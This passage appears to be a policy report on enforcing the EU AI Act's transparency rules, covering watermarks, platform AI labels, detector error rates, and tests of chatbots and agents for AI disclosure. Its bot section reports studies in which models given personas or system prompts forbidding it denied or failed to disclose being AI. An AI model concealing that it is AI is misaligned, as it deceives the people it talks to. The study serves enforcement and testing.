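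Most apps in the study that named their model used one from a handful of developers, so if the law reached those developers, a few changes could bring marks to many apps. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest two legal ways to do this. The EU could classify the most advanced image models as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties under the AI Act, or it could treat a developer that sells ready-to-use access to its model as the provider of a system. The second seems more realistic because it needs only a broader reading of "system", but it would not cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights.

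Foreign apps are harder for regulators to reach. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that only three of the 40 providers outside Hugging Face had a listed address in the EU, although their own table contains four, in France, Spain, Lithuania and Cyprus. Twenty-three of the 40 systems had no mark at all, and only two of those systems' providers, the Spanish and Lithuanian companies, were in the EU. Most of the others were in countries such as China, Turkey and the United States, and two had no known location.

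Inspectors could document the missing marks remotely, but a fine against most of these companies would be hard to collect. An authority could try to have an app removed from sale, and Apple and Google would presumably respond faster than a developer in Hong Kong. However, the power in Regulation 2019/1020 to have online content removed is meant for serious risks, and a missing watermark may not qualify. An app store might still act voluntarily if an authority sent it a well-documented list.

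### No pass mark

Even for a cooperative company, the law does not state how good a mark has to be. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, argue that Article 50(2) suffers from structural gaps that companies cannot close by attaching labels to finished systems. Three of their objections concern enforcement most directly:

- There is no common format for content that people and AI have produced together. If an editor and a language model rewrite a text in turns, nobody can cleanly separate their contributions.
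- The law demands "reliable" solutions without defining reliability for systems that give different outputs to the same input.
- Proprietary watermarks prevent one company's software from reading another's marks, which conflicts with the requirement of interoperability.

They also describe a conflict in synthetic data that companies generate to train other models. If thousands of images carry the same watermark, the new model can learn to recognise the watermark instead of the objects. They suggest keeping two versions of the data, one for people and one for training.

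The reliability objection is partly mistaken, because an inspector can measure a detector's error rate from enough outputs, even if they are not identical. The training-data problem is real but matters little for the apps whose output floods social media. The Code partly addresses the interoperability objection, if companies meet the February deadline. Neither the Code nor the Act does much to address mixed human and AI text.

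Schmitt and colleagues are right that the criteria lack numbers, and the Code has not supplied them. It asks signatories to demonstrate low error rates but does not define "low", and until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own. If a watermark survives cropping in 90% of cases, one authority could call it robust while another orders an improvement, and the company would have a good argument on appeal. The AI Office could fix much of this by endorsing common benchmarks, which it can do after consulting the AI Board. Until it does, authorities have their strongest cases against generators that add no mark or offer no working detector.

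## Testing whether platforms label AI-generated posts

Even when a generator marks its output, TikTok and Instagram users learn that a video is AI-made only if the poster says so or the platform reads the mark and shows a label. Several large platforms promised such labels in 2024, and journalists and researchers have since tested whether they appear.

### One video from generator to viewer

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the simplest test. In October 2025 the newspaper made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file had signed C2PA metadata naming OpenAI. It then posted the clip to eight large platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the metadata, so nobody could check the clip's origin. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, but they had to open the description to see it, and it did not mention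 AI.

The chain can break at six points:

1. The generator adds no mark. The version of Sora for software developers added neither the metadata nor the visible logo that ordinary users got.
2. The mark disappears before upload, and not only through screenshots. A format conversion or simply saving the file again can be enough, according to Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*
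3. The platform does not read the kind of mark that the generator used.
4. The platform reads the mark but shows nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to develop C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data only internally.
5. The label is hard to find. In June 2025 Instagram's app often hid it behind a tap and its website had no AI labels at all, according to Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics.
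6. Someone copies the video and posts it elsewhere, without the original poster's label.

A platform could also look for invisible watermarks, but OpenAI did not share its Sora detector at the time. The Code of Practice's interoperability deadline should make watermarks easier to detect from February 2027, if platforms use the detectors.

### Posting known AI content

In autumn 2025 Indicator spent three weeks posting AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the 516 posts (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool, while Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results.

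Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved.

IPTC (2026) attributes much of the platforms' failure to label AI-generated posts to incompatible metadata. OpenAI and Google both use C2PA to mark files as AI-made, but they use different versions of it. Meta puts the same information in ordinary photo metadata, which several platforms do not check.

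| Platform | OpenAI's files | Google's files | Meta AI's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Recognised | Recognised | Not recognised |
| Pinterest | Recognised | Not recognised | Recognised |
| YouTube | Recognised | Not reported | Not recognised |
| Instagram | Apparently not read | Apparently not read | Some recognised |
| TikTok | Not reported | Not reported | Not recognised |

LinkedIn and Pinterest appear to have scored 67% because each labelled files from two of the three generators. If the test had used only OpenAI's files, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100%, and with only Meta's files LinkedIn would have scored zero. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which generators the tester picks, and are a poor guide to how many AI posts in an ordinary feed have a label.

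The method is much better at locating faults. Indicator also found that the device used for the upload affected the results, so a regulator would learn more from testing new combinations of generator, device and platform than from posting more of the same files. Ten generators, three kinds of device and six platforms make 180 combinations. Testing each one three times would take 540 posts, about as many as in Indicator's first test.

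Testers who make the files themselves know for certain that they are AI-made. But their files come from large companies' generators and usually still carry an AI mark when uploaded. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark, or remove the mark before posting.

### Sampling live posts

To measure how much AI content people see without a label, researchers have to decide which posts already online are AI-made. Stanusch and colleagues searched TikTok and Instagram in June 2025 for 13 hashtags, such as #trump and #health, in Spain, Germany and Poland, and examined the top 30 results. Two people judged each post independently, without seeing its caption or labels. After some practice, they disagreed on about 4% of posts and settled these by discussion. They classed 3.65% of the TikTok results as unclear.

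About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. On Instagram the researchers found only 13 such posts, three of them labelled. They reported that 58% of the AI content on TikTok was unlabelled on 16 June and 41% ten days later. The second figure is probably an error and looks like the labelled share, because their country results imply that roughly 60% was unlabelled on both dates. Creators had added all but one of the TikTok labels themselves. Only 17% of videos that mixed AI and real footage had a label, compared with 53% of wholly AI-made ones.

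In a follow-up, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) monitored 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI videos, which made it easier to be sure that the posts they counted were AI-generated. These accounts published 43,798 items between 13 August and 13 September 2025. About 55% had no disclosure, and TikTok had added its own label to 1.38%. One creator in ten labelled consistently and three in ten never did. The researchers found the accounts through TikTok's recommendations and chose them for specialising in AI content, so the results may not apply to people who only occasionally post AI videos.

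Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in 2026, covers misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The fact-checking organisation and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. They sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, making a video with a million views 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000, so that the sample reflected what people saw. Professional fact-checkers then assessed each post.

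AI-generated content made up 24% of the misinformation on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation had a visible label. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These add up to roughly 16.5%, so they seem to be shares of all the AI items rather than labelling rates for each platform. The published figures suggest the sample had about 200 AI items, including some 120 on TikTok and 45 on YouTube, which would mean that about 23% of the TikTok items and 4% of the YouTube items had a label.

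The rate is lower than in the AI Forensics studies, which is unsurprising because people who spread false claims have less reason to admit that the pictures are artificial. AI Forensics also counted a hashtag or a line in the caption as disclosure, which would make its rate higher.

Human judgement can bias these results in either direction. Reviewers are most likely to miss the most convincing fakes, and if the people who make them rarely label them, the true unlabelled share is higher than the measured one. Reviewers can also mistake real posts for AI. If 250 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and 55% of those have no label, wrongly flagging 3% of the 750 authentic posts adds about 22 "unlabelled" items and raises the measured share to 59%.

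### Changes since the audits

All of these audits predate the transparency duties, and nobody appears to have repeated one since August 2026. Indicator's test that month covered the AI companies' detectors, not the platforms. Two of the largest platform companies have also changed their rules, so the audit figures may be out of date.

YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced in May that the label would appear directly below long videos and on top of short ones. YouTube also began adding labels automatically when its systems detect realistic AI content that the uploader has not declared. Uploaders who disagree can change the label, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that it is wholly AI-made. The system is therefore weakest against uploaders who strip the metadata and lie about using AI.

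On 2 December, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook users must label realistic AI images, video and audio (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Meta had not previously required users to label images, the type of content that Instagram mostly missed in Indicator's second test. Meta will limit the reach of unlabelled posts it detects and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. Instagram already limits the reach of profiles that feature an AI-generated person without saying so, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

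Losing reach is probably a bigger threat to an account that depends on views than a regulator who would first have to find out who runs it. But the penalty only works if Meta detects the posts, and Harrison Dupré questions whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively.

### Who is responsible for a missing label

The AI Act does not require platforms to label other people's posts, but China's rules do give platforms labelling duties. The European Commission only encourages hosts to preserve marks and help people recognise AI content. The eight platforms that removed Sora's metadata would therefore not breach Article 50 by doing the same today. As providers of their own generators, companies such as Meta and Google must mark the output, but Article 50(2) does not require them to turn that mark into a label on their social networks.

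Professional deployers remain responsible for labelling their deepfakes. The Commission expects them to make sure people see the label when they first encounter the content, for instance through platform settings or contracts with distributors. An advertiser cannot rely on Instagram to detect the machine-readable mark, and would be safer putting a written label in the picture.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to public debate. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on realistic deepfakes, together with an easy way for users to declare them, as one possible measure. This measure can also cover deepfakes that private individuals post for non-professional purposes, which Article 50 of the AI Act exempts.

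However, the DSA lists this as something platforms' measures "may include", so a platform can argue that it reduces the risk in other ways. One unlabelled deepfake does not prove a breach. The Commission, which alone enforces these risk duties, would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole are inadequate, and repeated audits with results like Instagram's 14% would help. The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a benchmark for compliance with the DSA since July 2025, also commits its relevant signatories to detect malicious AI content and warn users about it.

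### What authorities and researchers can obtain

A national market surveillance authority can pursue individual posts, though its powers over hosts are limited, but it cannot order a platform to build a better labelling system. Articles 9 and 10 of the DSA set out how a platform must respond when a national authority orders it to act against illegal content or hand over information about a particular user. The power to issue such an order must come from another law, either Regulation 2019/1020 or, if that is not enough, national legislation.

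An authority can also report an unlawful deepfake through the platform's complaint form, as anyone can. If it sees a wider pattern, it can alert the national body responsible for the DSA, which can ask the Commission to look into it.

A regulator may not need to ask a platform who is behind a paid post, because Article 39 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of advertisements that shows who paid for each one and on whose behalf it appeared. This solves much of the problem of identifying who is behind a fake celebrity endorsement run as an advertisement, but the archive does not cover ordinary posts.

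Article 40(12) gives researchers who study systemic risks and meet certain conditions a right to publicly accessible data. Science Feedback first asked the six platforms in December 2024 for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied it. TikTok and YouTube gave access through their programming interfaces, and for the other three the researchers had to use search functions and third-party tools. Article 40(4) lets approved researchers apply for non-public data. Science Feedback submitted such requests in January 2026 and had received no reply when it published.

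Stanusch and colleagues tested labelling without the platforms' help. They created accounts through household internet connections. The data they could collect from Instagram did not show whether a post had a label, so they had an automated Android phone open each post in the app and check the menu for one. An authority could do the same, although it would be slow on a large scale.

Platforms publish some figures on labelled AI content, but seldom the ones needed to work out what share of AI posts is labelled. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that users saw labels on more than 330 million items on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024. TikTok has said it hosts 1.3 billion labelled AI videos. Neither figure gives that share without the number of AI posts that lack a label. Only the platforms can estimate that number for a whole service, and the Commission can request such information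 under the DSA.

### Why an unlabelled post is often legal

The audit percentages do not measure law-breaking. All the audited posts date from before August 2026, and repeating the audits today would still count many lawful posts.

Some AI-generated posts are not deepfakes in the legal sense because they are obviously fictional and so do not falsely appear authentic. More than 80% of the AI posts that Stanusch and colleagues found looked photographic, but some showed scenes that nobody would believe, such as Donald Trump as a toddler.

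Personal use is harder to judge from outside, because it depends on whether the person regularly earns money from the activity. Of the 354 accounts in the follow-up by Stanusch and colleagues, 129 had enough followers for TikTok's payment programme, but only 13% of their posts met its other requirements. Some accounts also earned money from sponsors or by promoting products. Someone who posts dozens of AI videos a day hoping to earn an income, but has not yet done so, is a borderline case, and an authority would probably need payment records to decide it. Professionals who live outside the EU are still covered, because the European Commission considers that anyone who posts a deepfake on the open internet foresees its use in the EU.

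Reposting can deceive people without anyone breaching Article 50. Stanusch and colleagues describe an AI-made clip of a huge explosion that its creator published on YouTube with a clear disclosure. Other users then reposted it without the disclosure on TikTok and elsewhere, presenting it as real footage from Iran. Under today's rules the creator would have complied, and the reposters would not be deployers because they had not used an AI system to make the clip. Only the DSA would give TikTok a reason to label it.

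## Detecting synthetic media that carries no mark

When a reposted clip has lost both its mark and its creator's disclosure, a platform or authority can judge only the content. Detection software gives each file a score and flags it as AI-made if the score exceeds a threshold the user sets. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more authentic files. A useful test therefore reports both the detection rate (the share of fakes flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of authentic files flagged).

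Researchers often report a detector's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random authentic file. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. A good AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold for flagging files. In *REALIS* (2026), a test of image detectors, one detector reached an AUC of 0.81 and wrongly flagged under 0.05% of real images, but it caught only 12% of the fakes.

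### What detectors look for

Image generators leave traces too faint for people to see. Many compute a small version of a picture and then enlarge it, which produces patterns in the fine detail that do not appear in photographs. As von Stryk and Keuper (2026) explain in *LAION-Mobile*, some detectors search for these patterns in an image's frequency spectrum, which separates fine detail from broad shapes. Others run the picture through a generator and measure how much it changes, because generators tend to reproduce AI-made pictures more accurately than photographs.

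Physical and biological errors are easier to explain to a court. Lips may not match the sound, or a hand may have six fingers. Fact-checkers look for such errors by eye, and some video detectors measure irregular motion between frames. Better generators make fewer of these errors.

Most recent detectors are classifiers trained on large sets of real and AI-made examples. For images, developers often take a large model trained for other purposes and add a small component that uses its output to classify images as real or fake. Text classifiers can learn typical AI phrasing. Another method for text measures how well a language model can predict each word, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

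A classifier trained to separate real from generated media can learn any difference between the two sets of examples, including irrelevant ones. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Perception Gap* that real and generated videos in some collections differ in frame rate and compression format. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in the metadata of Chameleon, an image benchmark. A detector that relies on such differences can score well in the laboratory without learning much about the signs of AI generation.

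### Images

In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They found the fakes through news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media. Reviewers accepted an image as fake only if a creator's disclosure, the original photograph, a visible generator mark or a published investigation confirmed it.

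| Detectors | Fakes caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dedicated image detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Six multimodal models specialised in forensics, average | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Eight general-purpose multimodal models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best single model | 60.0% | 1.6% |

One of the dedicated detectors averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight older benchmarks but scored 60.6% on this one. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of fakes caught and the share of photographs accepted as real, so guessing scores 50%.

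General-purpose models probably do better because they can assess whether a scene is plausible. Kimi K3 flagged a fake picture of the Hollywood sign burning, partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 accepted it as real because the light and terrain looked right. The collection contains only fakes that somebody had already exposed, and the models' training data may have included some of them, so detection rates for new fakes could be lower.

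Detection rates also fall as generators improve. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from X. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the detection rates of two dedicated image detectors dropped, from 70.7% to 41.7% for B-Free and from 74.7% to 39.3% for RINE. False positive rates changed little over time but ranged from 15% to 31% overall.

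B-Free wrongly flagged 27.8% of the authentic images in the X test and 3.1% of those that Yu and colleagues used. The X test took its authentic images from posts with misleading captions and classified them partly by software, so a few of the "false positives" may have been fakes. But most of the difference probably arises because Yu and colleagues used credited photographs, while pictures on X have often been compressed several times. An authority cannot assume that a false positive rate measured on press photos will hold for images on social media.

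Detectors also mistake ordinary phone photos for AI-generated images. Von Stryk and Keuper ran twelve openly available detectors on 9,115 phone photos. Several flagged 11% or less of the photos when their thresholds were set on images from older generators, but between 17% and 91% when the thresholds were set on a recent mix of real and AI-made images. At a false positive rate of 1%, none caught more than 3.8% of the AI images in that mix.

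Von Stryk and Keuper suspected that the AI processing in modern phone cameras causes such false alarms. Their collection cannot settle this, because only 212 of its 935,399 photos came from phones released in 2021 or later.

Commercial detectors do better. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected images, video and audio that people had reported as possibly AI-made in 2024. The best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fake images, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Nearly two-thirds of the images were fake, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the real ones.

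*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial tools on political images from social media. One of them, Reality Defender, caught about 94% of the fakes. Its accuracy figure implies that it also wrongly flagged about four of roughly 32 authentic images, but that sample is too small to give a reliable false-positive rate.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five commercial detection tools on 15 authentic images. ScamAI wrongly flagged six, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. But a tool that wrongly flags 18% of authentic images would still have a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 15.

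### Video and audio

Platforms compress a video again each time somebody uploads it. Liu and colleagues imitated this by compressing 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-made or AI-edited, between one and 20 times with settings typical of apps such as TikTok and WhatsApp. With 1% of real videos wrongly flagged as fake, the best of 18 openly available detectors caught 14.1% of the fakes, and only one other caught more than 4%.

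Five rounds of compression cut the AUC of the best detector, WaveRep, from 0.93 to almost 0.5. New generators and subjects alone cut that of another detector, Skyra-RL, from 0.74 to 0.63. The test was severe, since 60% of the videos were compressed five or more times, and a video that has been uploaded only once should be easier to judge. A platform that checks a file when it is first uploaded therefore has better evidence than an authority that finds a copy that has been re-uploaded many times.

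Compressed fakes mostly escape detection. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found that multimodal detectors classified videos as real more often as simulated sharing degraded them. People do no better by eye. Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips to 225 volunteers, who were right 54.7% of the time and mistook about a third of the genuine clips for fakes. The 13 AI specialists among them were no more accurate than the students.

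The commercial video tools were also weak. The most accurate one that Chandra and colleagues tested was right 78% of the time. The three that Lin and colleagues tested in September 2025 were right between 45% and 77% of the time, while calling every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time. Chandra and colleagues' commercial results date from December 2024, so newer versions may have improved.

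Three openly available audio detectors had AUCs of 0.99 or 1.00 on their original test data, but between 0.43 and 0.58 on the recordings that Chandra and colleagues collected. Even after further training on these recordings, such detectors were about seven points less accurate on other languages than on English, a problem for most EU authorities. The best commercial audio detector reached 89% accuracy, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers had partly relied on commercial detectors to decide which doubtful recordings were fake.

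Tests on clean recordings also miss weaknesses in speech detectors. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports that a leading commercial detector had an error rate under 0.1% on two clean benchmarks but 15.14% on a set with complex distortions.

### Text

Text detectors have the lowest published false positive rates. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online. It flagged two, or 0.01%.

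A free detector from the same developer did much worse. Its threshold was meant to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. On a benchmark of AI texts in languages other than English, it detected 36%, while Pangram 4 detected 71%.

The low false positive rates also depend on what counts as a positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero, another commercial detector, on essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero rarely labelled these essays AI-written, but its false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. Article 50 covers text that AI has altered as well as text it has written, so an authority could not simply ignore the mixed category.

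Good detectors can also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified 108 of 500 newspaper articles as human-written, although an earlier version of Pangram had classified them as AI-written.

### A million posts

Suppose an authority scans 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 (1%) are unlabelled deepfakes covered by the law. A detector that catches 90% of these deepfakes flags 9,000 of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 49,500 of the other 990,000 posts, so only about 15% of its 58,500 flags are correct.

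Reviewing the flagged items at ten minutes each takes 9,750 hours, or about six staff-years of 1,600 hours. A false positive rate of 0.1% would cut the number of flags to 9,990, 90% of them correct, and the review time to about one staff-year. The table adds three results from the tests above.

| Detector | Fakes caught | False positive rate | Posts flagged | Flags that are right | Review hours |
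|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 90% | 5% | 58,500 | 15% | 9,750 |
| Hypothetical | 90% | 0.1% | 9,990 | 90% | 1,665 |
| Best model for images, Yu and colleagues | 60% | 1.57% | 21,543 | 28% | 3,591 |
| Average dedicated image detector, Yu and colleagues | 27.6% | 11.6% | 117,600 | 2% | 19,600 |
| Best video detector, Liu and colleagues | 14.1% | 1% | 11,310 | 12% | 1,885 |

None of these tests supports a detection rate of 90% with a false positive rate of 0.1% for images, video or audio from the open internet. Commercial image detectors may come closest, with a false positive rate of roughly 1% in the 2024 collection. For text, Pangram 4 easily meets the 0.1% limit on web pages, but it missed 29% of the AI texts in other languages.

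Combining detectors does not necessarily make their flags more reliable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of one detector's flags would be right, compared with 13% of the flags from an ensemble of several detectors. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times the single detector's.

The calculation also overstates the share of flags that would be violations. Published false positive rates come from authentic files, but a social media feed also contains many AI-made posts that are lawful because a private person made them or because they are obviously fictional. Suppose another 100,000 of the million posts are of this kind. Even the detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 90,000 of them, correctly, as AI-made. Only 9% of the 99,890 total flags would be violations, and reviewing them all would take more than ten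 staff-years. Software could exclude posts that already have a label, but it cannot easily tell whether an account holder acts professionally.

Scanning whole feeds therefore makes little sense for a market surveillance authority. The platforms' public advertising archives are a better place to use a detector, because almost every advertiser acts professionally.

### Buying and testing a detector

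Governments have also funded detectors. Lin and colleagues tested three from Semantic Forensics, a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Each missed more than 80% of the fake political images, and two missed almost all of the fake videos. The programme had ended, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the detectors did poorly because of outdated training data and a lack of maintenance. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, has since continued the programme's mission.

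For an authority that buys a detector, regular updates matter as much as the initial test. A tender could require the supplier to report results at a fixed threshold and to repeat the test after every update.

The authority should also run its own test on posts from its own country. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.1%, a detector has to process about 3,000 authentic items without a false positive, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero each classified all 200 human texts correctly, but that result is still compatible with a false positive rate of 1.5%. Posts from before 2022 are an easy source of authentic material, as Visokay and colleagues showed for web pages, although they include no photos from current phones.

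People who want to deceive can alter their files to avoid detection, so tests on ordinary posts probably overstate how many deliberate fakes a detector will catch.

### What a score is worth as evidence

A high detector score is evidence only that AI made or altered the content. Regulators need separate evidence, such as account data or invoices, to establish the other elements of a violation, including who deployed the system and whether an exception applies.

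Even as evidence of AI involvement, a detector's score depends on how the case began. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has a 16% chance of being AI-written. If half are, the chance is 95%. A flag from a mass scan is therefore a weak reason to suspect anyone, but the same flag can considerably strengthen a complaint from the person depicted, provided the error rates hold for that kind of file.

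Authorities will probably receive complaints that cite an AI tool's assessment. Chrysidis and colleagues found that users who write Community Notes, the fact-checking notes on X, often link to answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence that an image is fake. In their test, Grok 4.1 Fast wrongly flagged 21% of the authentic images and missed 48% of the AI-made ones.

Agreement between detectors is stronger evidence if they make different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors built on different principles on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both flagged 5,278 of the pages (0.3%), about as many as chance would predict if their errors were unrelated. Agreement between two products from one developer is weaker evidence because they tend to miss the same texts. Agreement that a file is authentic is also less reliable than agreement that it is synthetic. For 37% of the fakes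 that Yu and colleagues collected, at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors classified the file as real.

The researchers who build these tests do not treat a detector's score as proof. Yu and colleagues used no detectors to select their images. Chandra and colleagues relied on detectors to classify audio as fake only if at least two agreed and a person could also hear signs of manipulation. Otherwise they searched for the original recording, read fact-checks and looked for errors such as badly matched lips. Their team leader rechecked a sample and reversed the verdict of "real" or "fake" on only 2.1% of the videos and none of the images. Volunteers who judged clips by eye did far worse, so a reviewer with ten minutes would do better to look for the source than to study the video.

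Comparing an edited photograph with the original can reveal changes that detectors fail to identify. Yu and colleagues include a case, reported by the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, in which somebody submitted a photograph as proof that a fire hazard was gone. AI had removed two parked vehicles from it. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and flagged the edited version, but anyone who compared the two pictures could see what was missing.

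An authority can often ask for the original, for example by requiring a suspected advertiser to produce its source files. The authority can use a detector's score to help decide which advertisers to ask, and can then base any fine on the company's own documents.

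## Finding undisclosed bots

Investigators can question a suspected bot, which they cannot do with a suspicious picture. How much this helps depends on where the bot operates. A company's chatbot has a known web address, an AI agent contacts people one at a time by email or phone, and AI-run social media accounts look like the millions of accounts run by humans.

### A test conversation with a company chatbot

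The sweep sketched earlier would check each chat window for a notice and ask the chatbot whether it is a machine. A longer conversation also tests whether the system corrects a user who has evidently mistaken it for a person, as the European Commission expects. An inspector could proceed as follows:

1. Open the chat in a fresh browser session, start a screen recording and note everything visible before typing. A banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough, and so is a greeting with the same content. A human name and photograph count against the company, and a technical line such as "this system uses LLMs" is insufficient on its own.
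2. Ask something that no menu would anticipate, such as whether a particular coat is warm enough for Finland in March. A chatbot that only returns prewritten answers is not an AI system under the Act and needs no notice.
3. Ask a question that makes sense only for a person, for example when the employee's shift ends.
4. Ask directly whether this is a human or a machine, then repeat the question in new sessions with different wording.
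5. Ask for a human colleague and check whether the chat shows who is writing after the handover. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI ones still need disclosure.

The third step is there because most people do not ask outright. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute described ambiguous conversations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions. Another 18% were personal questions, such as whether the other party was married, and 11% were requests for something an AI might not manage, such as a video call. In 37% of cases people did not explicitly probe at all, though some had misunderstood the task. A bot that discloses only in reply to "Are you an AI?" would leave many of these people uninformed.

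The fourth step needs repeating because the answer depends on how the question is worded. The same researchers gave 17 text models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and asked them direct questions. The disclosure rate ranged from 8% to 92% depending on the model, but the wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. Newer models may do better, but testing even a good bot takes more than one question. If a bot discloses 92% of the time and its answers are independent, one question has only an 8% chance of exposing a failure, while 20 questions have an 81% chance, since $1 - 0.92^{20} \approx 0.81$.

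Inspectors also need a rule for grading evasive answers. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) accepts a reference to training data as disclosure, even if the model stays in character. That is too lenient for Article 50, since an ordinary customer may not understand the reference. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) counts only an unambiguous statement that the system is AI, which is closer to what the Commission expects.

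#### When the bot denies being a bot

Gausen and colleagues also tested how easily a customer of an AI company can suppress disclosure. They gave six text models different system prompts, the hidden instructions that set up a bot. Most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when told only to be a helpful assistant, but less than half the time when given a name, sex and age. When the models were also forbidden to say they were AI, every model's disclosure rate fell below 1.5%.

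A shop that rents a chatbot may therefore be able to switch off disclosure with one sentence. The vendor could argue that its product complied when sold, and that the shop, as a deployer, has no duty under Article 50(1). The authority could reply that the Commission expects providers to keep people informed whoever the deployer is, and that a vendor has not designed a product to inform people if one sentence can stop it. The authority's argument seems stronger, but the Commission limits the provider's responsibility to the system "as placed on the market", which the vendor could cite in court.

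Vendors can avoid the dispute by putting a fixed notice in the chat window, outside the model's control. Adding a disclosure instruction to the prompt is less reliable. When Gausen and colleagues tried "Always disclose you are AI when asked", disclosure stayed below 25% where another instruction conflicted with it.

Some companies will claim that no notice was necessary because the AI was obvious. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it unclear how this exception applies beyond the Commission's examples, which include AI built into home appliances and assistants for trained staff. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a typical borderline case, in which a company thought it was enough to name its chat feature after a well-known chatbot, place an AI icon beside the name and open each chat with a message that AI can make mistakes. The opening message probably does satisfy Article 50(1),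 but the name and icon alone would be a risky defence for a product open to the general public.

### Agents that write, call and buy

People contacted by an AI agent did not choose to use an AI and may have no reason to expect one. The European Commission therefore wants an agent to disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot predict whether the agent will encounter people, it must build the agent to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Article 50(1) itself mentions only the disclosure that the agent is AI, so a provider could challenge the duty to name the user.

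Suppose that someone asks an agent to organise a weekend in Lisbon. Applied to that trip, the guidelines give roughly these results:

| What happens | Is disclosure needed? |
|---|---|
| The agent buys a flight from an airline's automated system | No, because no person is on the other side |
| The agent emails a hotel about a late arrival | Yes, for example with a label at the top of the email |
| The agent phones a restaurant | Yes, in spoken words at the start; a tone is not enough |
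| The agent drafts an email, which the user properly reviews and sends | No, because the user is the correspondent |
| The user could check the agent's emails but never does | Yes, because the mere possibility of review does not count |
| The agent asks the user to authorise a payment | Yes, to the user, as a reminder |

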